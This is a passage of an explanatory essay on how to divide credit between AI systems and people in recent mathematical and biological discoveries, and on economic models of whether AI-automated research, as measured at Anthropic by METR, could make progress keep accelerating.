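Each side gets half the credit if the agents had no chance of succeeding alone (q = 0), and the agents get all of it if they were certain to succeed (q = 1). A week earlier, Cogentic had improved a 1992 guarantee on how long it takes to factor large numbers, with no human input after the first prompt (Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026)). So q is above zero for some problems of this kind, but success on one problem is weak evidence about another. DeepMind could estimate q by rerunning the agents without Pagano, but it would have to use a model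 trained before the proof became public, since a newer one might have been trained on it.

Participants' accounts are of limited help in assigning credit. In the letter that thezvi quotes, Levent Alpöge says he saw that two ideas from a simplified setting might combine, and steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards the right analogue. Claude far outpaced him near the end and suggested, among other things, the length of a crucial chain of steps. Alpöge describes who did what, but not whether he or Claude could have done the other's part.

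The roles of AI and people also vary between papers that use the same system. Aletheia produced all the mathematics in one paper, using methods from a field its human colleagues did not know. In another, it supplied the overall strategy and mathematicians worked out the details, as The Decoder describes. People wrote the final text of both papers, because whoever signs a paper is responsible for its contents.

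### Formalising a 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its original proof was 15,000 pages long, which Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* called unprecedented. In October, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announced a computer-checked version. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

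At least three inputs were probably essential: the earlier mathematicians' proof, the agents and the staff who directed them. If the project would have failed without any one of them, the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. The shares are equal even though the mathematicians spent decades on their part and the agents 24 days, because the Shapley value depends only on what would be lost without each input.

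The speed-up is easier to measure than to attribute. If the agents worked through all 15,000 pages, they covered 625 a day. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013) describes how Gonthier's team formalised a 255-page part of the same classification in six years, or about one page every nine days. At that rate, Axiom's project was more than 5,000 times as fast in pages per calendar day. We can't credit all of that to AI, because Gonthier's team had to build much of the supporting library of mathematics first, and later projects could draw on far larger libraries.

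Formalisation is better suited to experiments than discovery is, because a long proof breaks into thousands of smaller steps. A company could have staff direct the agents on a random half of the steps and let the agents work alone on the rest. The difference in speed or failures would measure how much human direction adds, at least for steps that don't depend heavily on one another.

### The dispute over the enzyme system

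Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026)). Nobody yet knows what the system does. It combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a neighbouring gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The gene-editing tool CRISPR came from a bacterial system with similar repeats.

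Anthropic's evidence comes from the agents' own records. Its scientists told Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, and about 950 agents searched 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for 21 hours. The instructions did not mention repeats, according to smartmania.cz's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. One agent noticed the repeats when it read the DNA next to an odd group of enzymes as plain text. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues conclude in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that language models can detect anomalies and start biological discoveries on their own.

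Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he had been studying the same systems for four years. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript with Claude while using it for his research. He and his colleagues had also analysed data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used as evidence. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the messages and figures he provided seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see them.

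Mestre suspects that prior knowledge and human direction shaped the search more than the word "autonomous" implies, but he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The biologist Ilya Finkelstein points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The scientists supplied five example enzymes and ran the laboratory experiments. A 2021 study had already described one of the enzymes and the stretch of DNA beside it, though not the repeats (Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*).

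The best evidence on how the search worked comes from ten further searches that Anthropic ran. The agents nearly always found the same group of enzymes, but they never read the neighbouring DNA, so they missed the repeats every time. This is evidence against the idea that the instructions led straight to the answer. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Claude had memorised Mestre's work, since that would have given the agents a reason to look for the repeats.

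But the reruns also show how much a little guidance could have helped. Of the eleven searches, only the original succeeded. When Anthropic's team gave the best models the DNA sequence directly, the models spotted the repeats in at least 90 per cent of tries. One extra sentence telling the agents to read the DNA beside each enzyme might therefore have raised the chance of success from about 9 per cent to about 90. More computing could have achieved the same. With a 1 in 11 chance per search, 25 independent searches, using some 5 billion tokens in total, would succeed at least once about 90 per cent of the time.

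These chances are rough, because a true success rate of 26 per cent would still produce ten failures in a row one time in 20. Both sides can still be largely right. Claude appears to have noticed the repeats without being told to look for them, and Mestre appears to have known about them earlier. "Autonomous" describes Claude's noticing the repeats better than it describes the whole project, since people chose the enzyme family, supplied the examples and tested the result.

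Mestre's years of work and the agents' 21 hours both count towards civilisation's cognitive throughput, but if the systems are the same, the two findings add only one discovery to its cognitive output. If Mestre would have published soon anyway, Anthropic's search mainly brought publication forward.

### When does attribution matter for the total?

We can measure a joint total without dividing the credit for it. If the example firm's output rises from 10 to 20, it has doubled, regardless of who contributed what. We can also count theorems proved or drugs approved in this way.

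Attribution matters when we add up gains from separate studies. In the example firm, one study might find that AI adds 9 and another that the redesign adds 7, each measured after the other change. Both would be right, but their sum is 16, and the true gain over people alone is 10. If each study took place before the other change, they would find gains of 3 and 1, and the sum would miss more than half of the true gain. Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy can be too high or too low for the same reason when they combine trials from firms at different stages of reorganisation.

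How gains are credited matters even more for acceleration. Suppose the firm introduces AI in the first year and redesigns its work in the second. Output goes from 10 to 13 and then to 20, so its growth rate rises from 30 to 54 per cent. An analyst who credits everything to AI would see AI's contribution grow from 3 to 10 in a year and might expect similar growth to continue. But if the AI system has not improved and the redesign is complete, output stays at 20 in the third year and growth falls to zero.

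If many firms reorganise at different times, these one-time gains will be spread over years, and national growth could look like a lasting acceleration until most of the firms have finished. The productivity J-curve also distorts the picture, because some of the work of reorganising goes unmeasured. To distinguish one-time redesigns from continuing progress in AI, economists could look at firms that reorganised several years ago. If their output still rises each time a better model arrives, with no further redesign, AI is driving the growth.

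## Does more research effort keep speeding up progress?

AI could keep raising civilisation's growth rate if it speeds up the research that improves AI and other tools for thinking. But twice as many researchers do not always make progress twice as fast. Economists usually link effort to progress with an equation developed by Charles Jones:

growth rate of technology = a × R^λ ÷ S^β

R is research effort, S is the level of technology and a is a constant. λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, and if it is 0.5, the pace rises only by a factor of 1.4. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the level of technology halves the growth that a given effort produces.

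Growth is steady only if R^λ and S^β grow equally fast, which means

growth of technology = r × growth of research effort, where r = λ ÷ β

If r is 2 and effort grows by 3 per cent a year, technology grows by 6 per cent a year. Research effort can therefore rise for decades without raising technology's growth rate. If effort stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

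*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields, by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers, so a researcher paid twice that wage counts as two people.

The density of computer chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its original level. The table shows similar falls elsewhere. The crop figures are ranges because the economists used both a narrow and a broad definition of relevant research.

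| Result | Period | Change in research productivity a year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 7 to 11 years |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21 years, or no fall |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | −5.1% | 14 years |

They studied single products because national totals can mislead. Suppose 100 researchers work on one product, and later 1,000 work on ten products, 100 on each. If every product improves as fast as the first one did, the economy's growth rate is the same but total research has risen tenfold. Research productivity would seem to have fallen by 90 per cent, although no product had become harder to improve. But research productivity also fell within single products such as chips and corn, so the growing number of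 products can't be the whole explanation.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on what we count. In cancer research, the years of life saved per scientific publication fell by 0.6 per cent a year, but the years saved per clinical trial fell by 5.7 per cent a year. Chip researchers also worked on energy use and reliability, which a count of transistors doesn't measure. The writer Alexey Guzey objects to using total factor productivity as a measure of innovation, because many other things affect it.

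Another objection is that the method counts only proportional gains, though these are the right measure for questions about acceleration. Chip research did become vastly more productive when measured by transistors added per researcher.

Duplication could also explain part of the fall. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers are worth only 4.2 times as much, so ideas have become 4.2 times harder to find rather than 18. But this doesn't change r, which depends only on how fast technology and effort grew. Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year and research effort by 6.8 per cent, in logarithmic terms, so r was about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort led to about five doublings of density. For the whole American economy, r was about a third, so each doubling of effort led to only about a third of a doubling of total factor productivity, even though research productivity fell faster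 for chips.

### When AI does the research

In all these cases, effort grew because firms and governments paid for more researchers. If AI could do all the research on AI software, effort would grow with the software itself. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If R is proportional to S, the equation becomes

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λ − β)

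The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1. Each doubling of research effort must therefore more than double software quality. In the equation for Good's loop, φ equals 1 + λ − β, so this is the same condition as φ being above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continued without limit, all the doublings together would take eight months.

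In this model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings completed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5 |
| 1 | The same | 12 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | No limit after 5.5 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | No limit after 2.7 months |

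In the last two cases, physical limits would stop the growth before software became infinitely good. The case with r at 0.7 shows that a self-improving system can progress rapidly without accelerating. Software would improve 32-fold in about ten months, though each doubling would take longer than the last.

### How large is r for AI software?

We can estimate r before AI can do all the research by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in the number of researchers. Forethought collects estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

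| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to AI, but its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so r may be below 1 even there. It also measures the computing needed to train a system, while the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing needed to run them. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It comes from dividing efficiency growth of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

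Forethought then raises its estimate to between 1 and 4, because these studies leave out improvements made after the main training and gains in what models can do. It next lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra hardware, and that part would stop if hardware were fixed. The final range is centred on 1 in proportional terms, so it barely favours either outcome. Forethought still considers a software-only explosion at least "decently likely".

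In practice hardware would keep growing, which helps even if r is below 1. If the number of AI researchers rises with both software and computing power, software growth settles at

growth of software = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth of computing power

with growth rates measured as slopes of the logarithm. If r is 0.7 and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, software improves about 8.5-fold a year. That would be fast, but its growth rate would be constant.

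### Can a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines thinking and computing power with the constant-elasticity formula, giving each half the weight. If ρ is negative and computing power is fixed, software progress has a top speed however many AI researchers there are:

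top speed = today's speed × 2^(−1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.2, the top speed is 2⁵, or 32 times today's.

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Speed with 100,000 times as much | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Near the top speed, extra researchers add almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows even if r would otherwise be high enough for an explosion. Epoch AI made this objection using a ρ of −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. Other estimates for the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought.

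Forethought replies that these estimates describe factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase the amount of thinking many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

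A more direct reply is that chips matter to research because they run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Over the past decade, the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments close to their size, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the objection, which sceptics may raise, that only experiments of that size matter.

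These replies make a severe limit less likely, but they don't establish a value for ρ. Forethought settles on −0.2 to 0 mainly because it finds a top speed below 10 implausible, which is a judgement about what brilliant researchers could do with today's chips. It also expects the choice between −0.2 and 0 to matter little until thinking has grown 100,000-fold, but in the table the results for the two values already differ threefold at 1,000-fold growth. Estimates of ρ from the available data on AI companies depend too heavily on the method to settle the matter.

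Despite these limits, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software explosion. It defines this as effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better software) growing 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

The largest models take months to train, which could also slow the loop. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more capable model. Training time would therefore delay an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

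### How many researchers can usefully work at once?

Even with enough chips, a million AI researchers may get in each other's way. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two copies of a factory make twice as many goods, but two copies of a research paper are worth no more than one. Extra researchers help only if the work can be split into different useful parts and the results combined.

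The standard equation allows for duplication through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, often in several rounds. A good simulator would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and assumes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

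AI research has two constraints of this kind. Many calculations have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments but can't always finish one sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems have some advantages here because a new copy starts with everything the original knows, without years of education, but copies also share the same blind spots. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching to AI researchers, followed by a new limit.

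Trammell distinguishes three cases, which Forethought's example can illustrate. The example assumes that each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The number of AI researchers doubles each time, but the number who can usefully work at once may rise more slowly.

| Case | Rise in useful researchers per doubling of software | Length of successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
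| Coordination keeps up with the number of researchers | 2-fold | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months | Same explosion as before |
| Coordination improves more slowly | 1.75-fold | 2, 1.7, 1.5 months | Slower explosion |
| Coordination just offsets the harder ideas | 1.5-fold | 2, 2, 2 months | Steady exponential growth |

In the steady case, automation can still raise the growth rate, but only once. So in Trammell's model, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed hardware.

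Hardly anyone has measured how fast coordination improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much that limit rises with better coordination tools.

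A larger group also reaches the harder ideas sooner, and the resulting slowdown could be mistaken for poor coordination. One way to avoid this mistake would be to compare how long each group takes to reach the same target. If 10 agents take ten days and 100 take two, ten times the effort has made progress five times as fast, and λ is about 0.7. If 1,000 agents still take nearly two days, adding agents has almost stopped speeding up progress. In Paliskara and colleagues' trials with shared budgets, larger groups left more agents idle, although those agents were serving different users rather than working towards one goal.

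### Is AI research speeding up now?

The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

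METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI equates five points with one doubling of the length of task a model can do, so the faster rise in scores would mean that the proportional growth rate of task length had also increased. For example, going from 10 to 19 points a year would mean task length growing 14-fold a year instead of 4-fold.

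The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were. Anthropic catching up with the best models could also explain the difference. If the best models improve by 14 points in a year and a company goes from 5 points behind them to level in that time, its models improve by 19 points, or 36 per cent faster, even though progress at the frontier hasn't accelerated.

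METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which implies that without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

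AI mostly helps by assisting people rather than replacing them. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August and contributed to more than 90 per cent. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Doubling the speed would therefore require large gains on the work that people still lead.

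Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

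Anthropic has set a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that triggers stricter safety measures. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

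On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

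### Better experiments and better algorithms

A laboratory short of chips can get more from them by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming skill did not affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

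If that advantage carried over to a company's real research, each chip used for experiments would do the work of 2.3 chips. The advantage is evidence for Forethought's reply that better thinking can partly make up for scarce hardware. But a company's research agenda is much broader than eight tasks, and choosing experiments well doesn't shorten those that have to run for weeks.

The models' efficiency in these tests has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it rose about tenfold in ten months, from roughly a quarter of the best experts' efficiency to more than twice theirs. This is ordinary exponential growth, with no sign that the doubling time is shortening, even though AI passed the experts suddenly.

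Algorithms have also become more important than the size of training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This fits METR's finding that training compute did not cause the speed-up. Chips may still limit research, because a company also needs them for the experiments that come before a final training run. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

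Part of the progress comes from what developers do after a model's first training stage. In that stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
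| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, because OpenAI had improved it through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. An observer who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed most of this progress, and could miss an acceleration too.

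According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Whether progress speeds up depends on r and on coordination, and the history of algorithmic progress doesn't directly measure either under automation.

### A faster pace or a pace that keeps rising?

Progress that is now twice as fast as before could lead to very different futures. The table shows three possible paths, assuming that λ is 1 and that software used to double every year while research effort grew by 64 per cent a year, which implies an r of 1.4.

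| What AI does to research effort | Pace now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it once, after which it grows as before | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Makes it grow twice as fast, in logarithmic terms | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Does all the research, so effort grows with software | 2.0 | 3.3 | 9.6 | No finite value |

A one-time gain fades because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If every researcher received the same AI assistant and it never improved, Anthropic's pace would eventually return to its old value. To keep the pace at 2, AI's help has to keep growing. The pace keeps rising only if the extra progress adds enough research effort to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

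We can't distinguish these paths using METR's figure of 1.9, because it only compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after. There are some hints of a further rise. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, mentions evidence that some growth rates have increased again recently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi points out that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

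Unreleased models can also distort the trend. If an analyst dates older models by their release but new ones by when they were ready inside the company, recent progress seems faster than it was. A two-month shift would make a year's progress appear to have taken ten months, raising the measured pace by 20 per cent.

Kaplan's charts include an unreleased Anthropic model from November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the model scored markedly higher than Claude Fable 5.2. That jump could come from a faster trend or from a single good idea.

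Only full automation would really test the loop, because partial automation can make the pace of progress rise steeply even if r is below 1. If the pace keeps rising after AI has taken over the last essential tasks, and the supply of chips is growing no faster than before, better software must be adding research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.
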